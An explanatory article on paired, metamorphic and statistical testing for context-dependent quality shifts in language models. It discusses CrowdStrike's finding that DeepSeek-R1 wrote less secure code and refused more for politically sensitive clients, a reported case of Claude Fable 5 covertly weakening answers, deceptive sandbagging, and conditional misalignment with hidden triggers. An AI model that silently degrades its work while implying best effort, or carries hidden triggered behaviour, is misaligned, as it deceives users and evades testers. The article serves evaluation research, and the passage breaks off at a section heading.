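# Differential and Metamorphic Testing for Context-Dependent Quality Shifts in AI Models

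## What a context-dependent quality shift is and how a paired test looks for one

A large language model produces text or computer code in response to a written prompt, which usually includes details besides the task, such as who is asking, what company they work for, and where the company is based. A context-dependent quality shift is a change in how well the model does the task, caused by part of the prompt that should not affect quality. Testers look for such shifts by giving a model the same task with and without the extra text and comparing the quality of the results. The method borrows from two software engineering techniques. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs one program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as a rule requires (a metamorphic relation). In differential testing, a tester runs two or more programs on the same input and examines where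 their outputs differ.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, includes such a pair. The task for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was to write PHP code that handles payments. The model produced secure, ready-to-use code for the original request. When the words "for a financial institution based in Tibet" were added, it wrote secret values directly into the code and used an unsafe method to read what users submit. The code was not even valid PHP, yet the accompanying text still described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

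The added phrase is the modifier, and the request without it is the neutral prompt. If the bank's location is irrelevant to writing a payment handler, the two prompts should produce code of the same quality on average.

### The definition

Suppose a tester has $N$ tasks and some way of scoring outputs, with higher scores for better work. Write $q_i(m)$ for the model's expected score on task $i$ when the prompt contains modifier $m$, meaning the average over all the outputs the model might give. Write $q_i(0)$ for the expected score on the same task with the neutral prompt. The shift is

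$$\Delta(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,q_i(m) - q_i(0)\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the paired difference for task $i$, which is the score with the modifier minus the score without it. $\Delta$ is the average of these differences over the $N$ tasks, and a negative value means the modifier lowers quality. If each output scores 1 for secure code and 0 for anything else, then $q_i$ is the probability of secure code, and $\Delta = -0.08$ means eight fewer secure outputs in every hundred. Some graders give higher scores to worse outputs (CrowdStrike's scale runs from 1 for exceptionally secure to 5 for critically vulnerable), in which case a positive $\Delta$ means the modifier lowers quality.

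*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses almost the same formula to measure the effect of putting meaningless text before an exam question, but it also averages over ten such texts before subtracting the neutral score. This extra average matters when a claim is about a kind of modifier rather than one exact wording, because a result for "based in Tibet" alone might partly depend on those particular words.

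The average can also mislead because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. When Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 rose by only 0.3 percentage points. But after a correction for sampling noise, accuracy fell by 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, while other questions became easier. So $\Delta$ needs to be reported with the individual paired differences.

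The formula cannot show whether the modifier was irrelevant to the task. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of security in generated code, uses the same subtraction to measure how much a model gains or loses from seeing other parts of the software project it is working on. Those parts may well bear on the task, so a difference often just means the model used the information. Calling $\Delta$ a quality shift therefore requires a separate judgment about the task and the modifier, which more sampling cannot provide.

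### The five steps of a test

The tester first chooses tasks that a person or program can grade and that are neither so easy nor so hard that the score cannot change. A model that always fails a task cannot do worse on it. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on which gpt-4.1 was right only 3.8% of the time. Irrelevant text barely changed its score, partly because the score was already close to zero.

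Next the tester writes the modifiers, decides where in the prompt they go, and keeps everything else the same. CrowdStrike added its phrases to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user message. Zhang and colleagues inserted theirs as an extra user message before the question. A careful design also includes a placebo modifier, text of the same length and form without the feature under test, to check whether adding any text at all changes the score.

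The third step is to sample several outputs for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question under the neutral prompt and 20 with irrelevant text in front (two for each of the ten texts). CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times. With 50 tasks and 121 versions of the prompt, that came to 30,250 requests per model.

Then a grader turns each output into a score. The grader may be a suite of automatic tests, a program that scans code for flaws, a person, or a second language model, known as an LLM judge. Before grading, the tester has to decide what the score counts. *A.S.E 2.0* builds each generated program, runs functional tests on it and attacks it with a known exploit, which sorts the programs into four groups: those that do not build, those that fail a functional test, those that work but are vulnerable to the exploit, and those that work and resist it. A modifier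 that caused broken builds could lower the share of secure programs as much as one that caused exploitable holes. The difference matters to developers because they will notice a broken build but may miss a hole.

The last step is the comparison within each task. The figures below are invented, with five outputs per prompt, each scored 1 for secure code and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Neutral prompt | With modifier | Paired difference |
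|---|---|---|---|
| Payment handler | 4 of 5 secure | 2 of 5 secure | −0.4 |
| Password storage | 5 of 5 secure | 4 of 5 secure | −0.2 |
| File upload | 2 of 5 secure | 3 of 5 secure | +0.2 |

The estimated shift is the average of the last column, about −0.13. There are too few tasks and samples for this to be convincing evidence of a shift. Each task's score is based on five outputs, so it can change only in steps of 0.2, and one unlucky output is enough to produce the entire difference on password storage.

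Subtracting one column's overall average from the other's would also give −0.13. Pairing doesn't change the estimate, but it reduces the uncertainty because the large differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better. Wang compares pairs of models, but the same reasoning applies to pairs of prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance if the tester ignores the pairing and takes one answer per problem. With pairing and several answers per problem, a difference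 of 2 to 4 points is typically enough.

### Why one pair proves nothing

A language model builds its output piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a range of likely ones. The same prompt can therefore yield sound code once and flawed code the next time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) models each output as a single draw from a distribution, so a difference between two outputs may come from random sampling and not from the prompt.

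A pair like the payment handlers can easily arise by chance. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no modifier. Suppose that every task carried this risk and that mentioning Tibet made no difference. The chance of a secure output from the neutral prompt and a vulnerable one from the modified prompt would then be 0.81 × 0.19, or about 15%. Among 50 tasks, about seven or eight would produce such a pair, and anyone looking for a striking example could pick the best of them. CrowdStrike describes the effect as a long-term average rather than relying on the example, and says that the flawed code will not appear every time.

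Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it samples, does not make a single pair reliable. Wang points out that it can change the average score as well as the noise, so the tester no longer measures what users get at the ordinary setting. Repeated sampling works better. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had each of three models write three separate C++ programs for each of 851 programming problems, to see whether the flaws belonged to the models or to particular samples. The rate of memory and arithmetic errors at run time varied by no more than 1.8 percentage points within a model. A single program is weak evidence about the model that wrote it, but the formula compares rates, which are fairly steady over hundreds of programs.

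### What does not count as a shift

Rauba and colleagues propose sampling several outputs from each of two prompts and asking whether the two sets differ from each other more than outputs to the same prompt differ among themselves. They measure difference as distance in meaning, without using right answers. This suits their goal of detecting any effect of a change in the prompt. But changing a prompt can alter an output in many ways without making it worse, and a test for quality shifts has to ignore those differences.

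Refusals are the easiest to recognise, and they contain no work to grade. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and reported this figure separately from the vulnerability rates. If refusals score zero, a model that refuses half its tasks and does the rest perfectly gets the same average as one that attempts every task and fails half. Dropping refusals and averaging the remaining scores can also mislead, since a model may refuse some tasks more often than others, and the averages for the two prompts would then cover different tasks. It is cleaner to report the refusal rate separately and compute paired differences only over tasks with graded answers under both prompts.

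A change of tone affects how a reply is written but not the work itself. The reply to the Tibetan bank might be more formal, or open with a paragraph about banking rules, and then give the same code. A test suite would score the two replies equally, but a human or an LLM judge may not, so the choice of grader matters.

A change in the request itself is harder to rule out. The phrase "for a financial institution based in Tibet" gives both the type of organization and its location. The type arguably does bear on the task, because a bank might reasonably want stricter checks and fuller records than a hobby shop. Code that differed in those respects would be a sensible answer to a slightly different request. But no reading of the prompt would justify hard-coded secrets. Most cases fall between these two, and the tester has to argue that the modifier doesn't change what counts as good work.

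### Why a silent shift matters more than a refusal

A user who receives a refusal knows it and can rephrase the request, try another model or write the code themselves. When the model instead produces worse work than it could have, the user sees only that output and not the better one a neutral prompt would have produced. If the flawed output comes with assurances about best practice, the user has little reason to look for a better version.

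Developers accept this distinction in principle. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, allows a model to decline all or part of a task without giving reasons. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which it defines as intentionally giving a lower-quality response while implying that it is the model's best. The model should instead act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

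Five months after that document's January date, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that did something close to what the document forbids. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the system weakened its answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, while its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology came with a visible notice. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, many of them specifically to the concealment, and the company apologised. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests would openly pass to a less capable model, and developers using the model's API would get a reason for each refusal. The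 safeguard was not a context-dependent quality shift as defined here, because the task itself triggered the weaker answers. It was also deliberate, and Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page safety document. If a model picked up a shift by accident in training, there would be no such disclosure, and outsiders would have to find the shift by testing.

### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about what these tests have found. Some think irrelevant context does change the quality of a model's work. The CrowdStrike test is the best-known evidence that a politically loaded modifier can have this effect, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that even strings of nonsense words can change which questions a model gets right.

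Sceptics hold that most reported shifts are measurement artefacts caused by too few samples, unreliable graders or modifiers that changed the task. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz tried to repeat the CrowdStrike result with several kinds of grader and saw no noticeable difference, but acknowledged that the attempt itself may have been flawed.

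A third group worries mainly about modifiers that nobody has thought to test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common training measures can leave bad behaviour in a model but hide it unless the prompt contains a certain feature, called a trigger. An ordinary test without the trigger would miss the behaviour.

These views differ on four questions: whether the changed part of the prompt was really irrelevant to the task, whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, whether it lies in the model's output or in the grader, and whether a tester can find a trigger without knowing in advance what it is. Believers and sceptics disagree about the first three, and better experiments on known modifiers could do much to settle that disagreement. They would help little with the fourth, because a paired test can only examine a modifier that somebody has already written down.

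## Testing software when no one knows the right answer

To test a program, people usually compare its output with the right answer. A test oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct, such as a table of known values or a trusted older program. Many programs have no practical oracle, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker gave an early account of it in 1982. Yoo (2010), in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, repeats her description of "non-testable" programs, which people write because they do not already have the answer.

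When a route planner suggests a route, for example, anyone can check that the roads join up, but checking that no shorter route exists can take as much work as finding one. Code from a language model is similarly hard to check. A payment handler can be written in many acceptable ways, so a tester cannot compare the model's code with a single correct version. Judging whether the code is secure takes an expert or an imperfect scanner.

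Two papers from 1998 proposed ways around the problem. Both compare outputs with each other instead of with a right answer.

### Differential testing

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes work at Digital Equipment Corporation on testing compilers for the C programming language. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. If two compilers are correct, a program should normally print the same results whichever one translated it. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and compared what happened, so nobody had to work out what the programs ought to print. If the compiler under test crashed, never finished or produced different results from the others, the system saved the case for a person to examine.

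The random programs had to be valid enough to reach the deeper parts of a compiler. Strings of random characters mostly produced error messages. Once the generator declared every name before using it and combined types correctly, some programs compiled and ran, and interesting differences began to appear. Cruder inputs also exposed bugs, such as one compiler's failure to read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros.

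Two compilers can give different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. Whenever results differed, the team generated the same program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the program if it broke the standard's rules. Agreement is also weak evidence that the compilers are correct, because several may share a bug.

A tester can send one prompt to several language models. A gap between their scores mostly shows that one model is better than another, not that a model's quality shifts with context. The comparison is more useful when the tester also adds a modifier to the prompt. If "based in Tibet" lowers only one model's scores, the cause probably lies in that model. If every model's scores fall, the phrase may have changed the task.

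### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a method that needs only one program. The paper observes that testers usually set aside the tests a program passes, although those results can help find bugs. One of its examples is a program that finds shortest routes. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x. A tester who cannot verify either distance can run the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, at least one is wrong.

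In *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004) report an experiment with 21 faulty versions of a shortest-route program. Swapping the start and the destination exposed more failures than reordering the places on the map. Their explanation is that the program goes through much the same steps on a reordered map, but searches from the other end after a swap.

They also give an example from trigonometry. For any angle in degrees,

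$$\sin(x) = \sin(180 - x)$$

Suppose that a program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 57.3°. A tester with no other source of sines cannot tell whether this is right. But 180 − 57.3 is 122.7, so the program should return the same value for 122.7°. It returns 0.8402. At least one of the outputs must be wrong, and the tester has found a bug without knowing either correct value. (The first output is in fact right to four decimal places, but the comparison cannot show which of the two is at fault.)

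A program that always returned twice the correct sine would pass this check, because its outputs for 57.3° and 122.7° would still be equal. The rule that the squares of sin(x) and sin(90 − x) must add up to 1 would catch the bug, because the faulty program's squares would add up to 4. Testers therefore use several rules. Chen and colleagues took a faulty sine program that gave correct answers for five familiar angles (0°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°) and applied ten rules to each angle. Half of the 50 checks failed. The rule sin(x) = sin(180 − x) exposed the fault at two of the five angles, another rule exposed it at all five, and two rules never exposed it.

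Tests for quality shifts have the same limitation as the test that misses the doubled sine. A model that writes equally insecure code for everyone will pass, because the test detects only differences between contexts.

### The relation stated formally

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the traditional definition. Let $f$ be the program and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is an input relation that implies an output relation:

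$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

In the sine example, $R_{\text{in}}$ is $x_2 = 180 - x_1$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. The tester starts with 57.3, called the source input, and uses it to make 122.7, called the follow-up input. The program violates the relation if $R_{\text{in}}$ is true and $R_{\text{out}}$ is false. A violation proves that the program has a fault only if every correct program would satisfy the relation.

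The output relation can be an inequality. Chen, Kuo and colleagues tested a program that computes temperatures across a heated plate by dividing the plate into a grid. They proved that when a user refines the grid twice, the temperature from the coarsest grid cannot fall strictly between the temperatures from the two finer grids. A program with one planted error gave correct or nearly correct answers in the simple cases but broke this rule. An inequality can also express a one-sided quality requirement, such as that a modifier should never lower the average score.

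### When the output is random

These relations assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input, but language models generally do not. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with or without a modifier, single outputs from the two prompts would still get different scores in about 31% of cases. A rule requiring equal scores would count all of these as violations.

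Taking more samples makes it even less likely that the two counts of vulnerable outputs will be equal. With five outputs from each prompt, the counts will differ about two times in three.

One possible remedy is to fix the starting point of the program's random number generator so that its results are repeatable. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, point out that this fails when two correct programs use their random numbers in a different order. Extra words in a prompt cause a similar problem because they change the probabilities from the first word of the reply onward, so the same random numbers can produce quite different text.

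Guderlei and colleagues instead treat the output for a given input as a random variable. Two programs count as equal if their outputs have the same distribution, meaning that each possible output is as likely from one program as from the other. In a separate paper, also from 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer combined this idea with metamorphic relations and called the result statistical metamorphic testing. Yoo describes the procedure for a relation under which the source and follow-up inputs should give equal results. The tester makes the follow-up input from the source input, runs the program $N$ times on each, and compares the two samples of outputs with a hypothesis test. If the samples differ by more than chance readily explains, the program fails.

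Yoo applied the procedure to a program that uses a partly random search to choose features for the next release of a software product. The order of the features in the user's list should not matter, but shuffling the list might still lead to a different selection, so Yoo compared the selections' scores rather than the selections themselves. In tests on 96 deliberately altered versions of the program, the method was effective against certain classes of fault. Yoo also warned that a faulty program may pass on one problem and fail on another, which is a reason to test a language model on many tasks.

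For comparing two averages, Guderlei and colleagues use a standard formula. With $n$ outputs in each sample, averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, and standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ (which measure how widely the scores vary), the tester computes

$$t = \frac{|\bar{x} - \bar{y}|}{\sqrt{(s_x^2 + s_y^2)/n}}$$

The top of the fraction is the difference between the averages, and the bottom is roughly the size of difference that sampling alone tends to produce. With 100 outputs per prompt and the usual 5% significance level, the tester rejects equality if $t$ exceeds about 1.97. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs from the neutral prompt are flawed. If 35 of 100 are flawed with the modifier, $t$ is about 2.4, so the tester rejects equality. If 30 are flawed, $t$ is about 1.6, which is too small to reject it.

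When there is no real difference, about one comparison in twenty will still come out significant at the 5% level. A test can also miss a real difference, which Guderlei and colleagues consider the more serious error because a faulty program then passes. In the example, 100 outputs may have been too few to detect a difference, so the result of 30 against 20 does not show that the modifier is harmless. Guderlei and colleagues mention earlier work that assumed a program was faulty until the data showed otherwise. Showing that a modifier has no important effect requires a test of that kind.

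The formula also relies on an approximation that they consider good enough above about 30 runs per input. With only five outputs per prompt, CrowdStrike's data can support conclusions about an average over many tasks, but only weak ones about any single task.

### The relation for quality shifts

A test for context-dependent quality shifts needs a statistical relation of the same sort. Write $S_i(0)$ for the score of a randomly drawn output on task $i$ with the neutral prompt, and $S_i(m)$ for the score with modifier $m$. The relation is

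$$\text{the prompts differ only in } m, \text{ and } m \text{ is irrelevant to task } i \;\Rightarrow\; S_i(m) \overset{d}{=} S_i(0)$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The neutral prompt is the source input and the prompt with the modifier is the follow-up input.

The relation compares the scores of programs rather than their text, because two secure payment handlers may have no lines in common. The scores must have the same distribution, not just the same average. On CrowdStrike's scale from 1 to 5, a model that always scores 3 has the same average as one that scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half, but half of the second model's programs are critically vulnerable. If the grader only passes or fails each output, the pass rate determines the whole distribution, so comparing pass rates is enough on any one task.

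A grader has to produce the scores, which brings back part of the oracle problem. But checking the relation requires less of a grader than an ordinary test does. A code scanner that is too strict by the same amount under both prompts can still give a fair comparison. The comparison becomes unfair if the scanner's errors depend on the modifier.

### Half a million tests on language models

Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no paper before 2018 that applied metamorphic testing to language-processing software. They found only one study before theirs that did so with large language models. It presented METAL, a 2024 framework with 13 metamorphic relations, which its developers tried on six tasks and three models. METAL also covers fairness, including whether results change with a user's demographic characteristics, according to Zheng, Zhou and colleagues' *Bidirectional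 Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). METAL's developers did not check how many of the failures it reported were genuine.

Cho and colleagues made that check part of a much larger study. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 different relations. Under most of these, the output should stay the same. One, for example, adds background about an industrial sector to a multiple-choice question, which should not change the answer.

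They built 36 of the relations into a tool called LLMorph and applied it to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs from a public dataset. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the open model Nous Hermes 2. Each test compared the output for a source input with the output for its follow-up.

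*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a shorter paper about the tool, gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked which features glaciers form. The passage it was given included the fact that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, but it did not contain the answer, and the model correctly answered "unknown". After the tool inserted extra spaces, the model answered "cirque".

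On average the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 did so in 14%, Llama in 18% and Hermes in 21%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates say little about current systems. Some relations failed far more often than others:

| Change to the input | Expected output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (same input twice) | Same | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
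| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two things in a one-way relationship | Opposite relationship | 80% |

The first row is a baseline for the others. Even when the input did not change, the outputs failed to match in 10% of about 11,200 tests. The rate was only 11% when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, the closest thing in the table to a modifier. The comparison is rough because they did not use both relations on the same mix of tasks. Still, a tester who saw only the 11% might blame the added sentence for failures that would mostly have happened without it.

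The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also see which errors the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the model answered the source input incorrectly but the relation held, often because the follow-up answer was wrong in a similar way. In about 11%, the source answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests a problem with the follow-up answer that the dataset's labels could not have revealed.

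Cho and colleagues did not design their study to find the quality shifts described here. They changed only the passage or sentence the model had to process and kept the instructions fixed. They also left out papers solely about fairness or bias, where changes to a person's identity are most common.

To see how much the results depended on chance, Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the original failure, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern. That conclusion seems too strong. The other 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer, and the rerun left out every test that had passed the first time. Some of those may have passed by luck, so the rerun cannot show how often a single run misses a real violation.

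### Where the false alarms came from

Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand (967 in their paper's results section) and judged about 60% to be genuine. They sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations, regardless of how common violations were in each, so the 60% may not hold for all violations. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

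The most common cause was a follow-up input that differed too much or too little from the source. Under one relation, adding a spelling mistake to a question should not change the answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Failure to answer the new question is not necessarily a fault in the model.

Other false alarms arose when the tool compared the outputs. For free-text answers, it used a small language model to score similarity in meaning and treated two answers as equivalent if they scored above 0.8 (1 would mean identical). In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the tool failed to match "unknown" with a differently worded reply that meant the same thing. In naming relationships, 24% occurred because a question had more than one right answer. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles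 I. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another did not have this problem because the model had to choose from three fixed labels.

Repeating a test does not remove these errors. Among false alarms caused by a bad follow-up input, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine violations. A badly garbled question will keep producing a different answer from the original question, so a test that fails consistently may still be a false alarm.

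Cho and colleagues contrast this with the rule that $x^2 = (-x)^2$. A tester can both produce $-x$ and compare the two squares exactly, so a correct program never causes a false alarm. Relations about language are not this precise. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, but a similar replacement of "great" with "superb" in a film review could reasonably raise a numerical score for how positive the review is. Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the task and on how finely the tester measures the output.

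According to Zheng and colleagues, a strict relation raises false alarms because small differences in wording can justify different answers, while a loose one misses real failures. Relations about computer code can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite a study which found that many publicly shared code transformations that were supposed to be harmless changed what the code did.

Adding a fixed phrase to a prompt avoids the most common of these errors, because the rest of the prompt stays the same and no software has to paraphrase it. The test is still imprecise, because someone has to decide that the phrase is irrelevant to the task and a grader has to score the outputs.

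### Single runs are still common

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 93 studies published up to April 2026, 70 of which apply metamorphic testing to language models. They find that researchers often run each test only once or a few times, which may be too few for firm conclusions. Nineteen years after Guderlei and Mayer's paper, they list statistical metamorphic testing for language models as future work. They call for repeated runs, comparisons between distributions and significance tests for violations.

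Some work already goes in this direction, including Rauba and colleagues' method. The survey also describes AgentAssay, a 2026 framework for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. "Inconclusive" would be a sensible verdict on the invented comparison of 30 flawed outputs with 20.

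## The view that irrelevant context really does change quality

Supporters of this view point to experiments, such as CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, in which a model did worse work when the prompt described a particular user or client.

### Code for politically sensitive clients

CrowdStrike's 50 coding tasks covered ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most then described a client (such as a bank or a healthcare provider), a place or group (Taiwan or the Uyghurs), or both. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's open-source model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API cannot explain the results.

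The share of vulnerable programs rose from the baseline of 19% to 27.2% when the prompt included the words "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 outputs, so the difference is about 20 programs.

Part of the increase may come from the prompt's mention of an industrial control system rather than from Tibet. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's work, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If the two tests were comparable, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 points of the 8.2-point increase.

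Tom's Hardware also gives a rate of 42.1% for code requested on behalf of the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of those requests, so if the test was the same size and CrowdStrike left out refusals, the figure is based on fewer than 100 programs. Withholding help from a terrorist group may also be justified, so Tibet and Taiwan are better tests of irrelevant context.

CrowdStrike published few of its results. Its lists contain 25 options for the client and nine for the place or group, counting "none" in each, so there are 225 possible combinations. It tested 121 but does not say which, and its own report gives exact vulnerability rates for only two, the baseline and the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It does not say how many other modifiers had an effect, or whether any made the code safer. The result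 for "based in the USA" would be especially useful as a placebo for "based in Tibet".

CrowdStrike's comparison with Western models is also incomplete. It reports how often two unnamed models wrote vulnerable code without any modifier but gives no figures for how the modifiers changed that rate, so readers cannot tell whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

The difference in refusals is much larger. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always wrote it. For some of these requests, R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, often with pieces of code, but then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the model without outside filters, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model itself. This is good evidence that R1 reacts to the name of the group.

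In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt that combined several sensitive terms about Uyghurs. One version had sign-up forms and an administrator's panel but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request, and 35% of the versions stored passwords with weak protection or none. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. CrowdStrike does not report how many times it made either request, so the comparison adds little to the main test.

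### How political training might affect code

Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that R1's insecure code may be a result of emergent misalignment, which Lawfare explains as training in one narrow area that leads to bad output on a range of other topics. On this account, political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, so the model behaved badly in general when those words appeared in a prompt, which included writing insecure code in coding tasks. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code.

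CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to tell whether this explanation is right. Emergent misalignment as Lawfare describes it is also not enough by itself, because it doesn't explain why R1 wrote good code when the prompt contained no sensitive words.

A better test would compare one of the models CrowdStrike studied with the model it was built from. DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that this version often had even stronger biases. If the original Llama lacks these biases, they probably came from R1's answers, though that wouldn't show that political training put them in R1.

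Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging opponents, or trying harder for American customers, whose projects received the most secure code in the tests. R1's training data may also have contained more good code from the United States than from Tibet. If so, code for other places with few programmers should be worse too, including places with no political importance to China.

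### The same problem for different developers

CrowdStrike used a language model to judge security, so its results depend partly on that judge. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using 1,055 competition-style programming problems with hidden tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. The study tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025.

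The prompt described the developer the model was helping. The 18 personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (man, woman and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). A neutral prompt gave no background. Each model wrote one program per problem and prompt. After the researchers removed unfinished answers from GPT-OSS, just over 36,000 programs remained.

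Before the main test, the researchers tried five ways of presenting the background and chose the one that led Gemini to mention it most, so background information may have weaker effects in ordinary use. Gemini included a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in about 65% of its replies. GPT-OSS mentioned nationality in 70% of its reasoning but only 17% of its final answers. The description clearly affected both models' output, although a greeting does not make code worse.

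| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with the neutral prompt | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Change with a persona | −3.6 to −0.2 points | +3.4 to +5.7 points |
| Personas with a significant change | 1 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Security warnings per 100 programs | 0.2 | 5.7 |

Gemini did worse with every persona. Gupta and colleagues report an average loss of 1.54 points, though the 18 results they list average 1.67. After correction for 18 comparisons, only the loss with the Indian non-binary junior developer persona was significant. With this persona, Gemini failed 78 problems that it solved with the neutral prompt, and solved 40 that it failed with the neutral prompt.

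GPT-OSS did better with every persona, so the study does not support a general claim that models write worse code for these groups. A bias against one group would not explain why all 18 personas moved a model's score in the same direction, though each model could have its own biases. Perhaps any description of a developer would have had the same effect. The study did not include a placebo modifier, such as a background of the same length without nationality, gender or experience.

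Comparing personas with each other is a better way to look for bias against a group. Senior developer personas scored an average of 1.1 points higher than junior ones in Gemini and 0.6 points higher in GPT-OSS. The Indian non-binary junior had the lowest score in both models. Other patterns differed between the models. For example, the Indian male junior had the second-smallest loss in Gemini but the third-smallest gain in GPT-OSS. These gaps are small and may be due to chance, since the researchers tested each persona only against the neutral prompt.

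The gain in GPT-OSS may be mostly an artefact of unfinished answers. The model ran out of space on 275 answers with the neutral prompt and on 177 to 228 with each persona. The published percentages match counts out of all 1,055 problems, which suggests that the researchers scored unfinished answers as failures. Among finished answers, the success rate is about 50% for the neutral prompt and 51% for the personas, so the average gain falls from about 4.5 points to 1.4. This comparison is rough because the finished answers cover different problems under each prompt.

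Gemini's code also scored lower for maintainability, a measure based on length and complexity, when the prompt included a persona. The code averaged 75.6 with the neutral prompt, 71 to 73 with senior personas, and 66 to 70 with junior personas. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote longer, more explanatory code for juniors. A beginner may want such code, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse help.

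Neither model showed a pattern in security. But programming puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases, and the scanner raised only 40 warnings across about 20,000 Gemini programs. With so few warnings, the test could not detect an effect like the one CrowdStrike reported.

### Users with less education or weaker English

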